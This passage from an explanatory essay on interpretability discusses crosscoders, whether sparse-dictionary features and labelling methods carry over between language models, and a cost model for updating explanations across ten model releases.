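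The bias comes from training, which rewards a crosscoder for using the same feature in both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes reserving some features for each model so that training does not push them to become shared. This should make real differences easier to find. The method is less useful for measuring how much two models have in common, because the researcher chooses how many features to reserve.

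Other findings also suggest common structure. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers, and representations shared across model sizes. They also cite a 2026 reanalysis in which much of the apparent overall similarity between networks disappeared after correction, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports that, in small networks that solve physics equations, dictionary features varied greatly with the random start, but the parts with the most effect were in stable locations even across separately trained networks.

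Methods may carry over better than findings. Lim and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which of Pythia 70M's features would reappear, using six statistics from a single dictionary. On Pythia 410M, it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 83% for a program trained on that model. On GPT-2, it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics, which raised its score to 77%, compared with 82% for a program trained on GPT-2.

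### The cost of ten releases

Suppose that explaining a first model costs $100 million, which is what would remain of a $10 billion job if s were 0.99. Call this cost C, and let r be the share of the work that carries over to each successor. If researchers update the explanation at every release, the total for n releases is

total = C × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − r)]

With ten releases and r at 90%, the nine successors cost $10 million each and the total is $190 million. At 30%, they cost $70 million each and the total is $730 million, not far below the $1 billion cost of starting over every time.

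This is too generous, because nobody knows in advance which old findings still hold. If checking them all costs a fifth as much as the original work, each successor costs another $20 million.

| Share that carries over | Total if checking is free | Total if checking costs a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $190 million | $370 million |
| 30% | $730 million | $910 million |
| Nothing, so no checking | $1 billion | $1 billion |

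At 30%, reuse then saves only 9%, and below 20% it would take less work to start over. Skipping updates is also risky. If each new release invalidates a random tenth of the remaining valid findings, only 39% of the original ones still hold at the tenth release.

As models grow, a map of an old model also covers less of a new one. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen3.8 has roughly 130 million by the earlier estimate. Even if every label from Qwen3-32B fitted one neuron in Qwen3.8, the labels would cover little more than 1% of the larger model's neurons.

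The evidence does not support either 90% or 30% as a general value of r. The figures of 30% to 64% for dictionaries come from repeated maps of one model, and the crosscoder's 95% probably overstates what two models share. All of these figures count features, whereas r is a share of the work, and the findings that carry over could be the ones that were easy to make. For a lightly fine-tuned version of a model, r seems more likely to be nearer 90%, since most of the weights barely change. For a model trained from scratch, even a rough guess would be hard to defend.

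Measuring part of r would not take much work for a fine-tuned model. Researchers could take 500 neurons with tested labels, repeat the tests on the fine-tuned version, and count how many labels still pass. For a model trained from scratch, they would first have to find each neuron's counterpart, if it has one.
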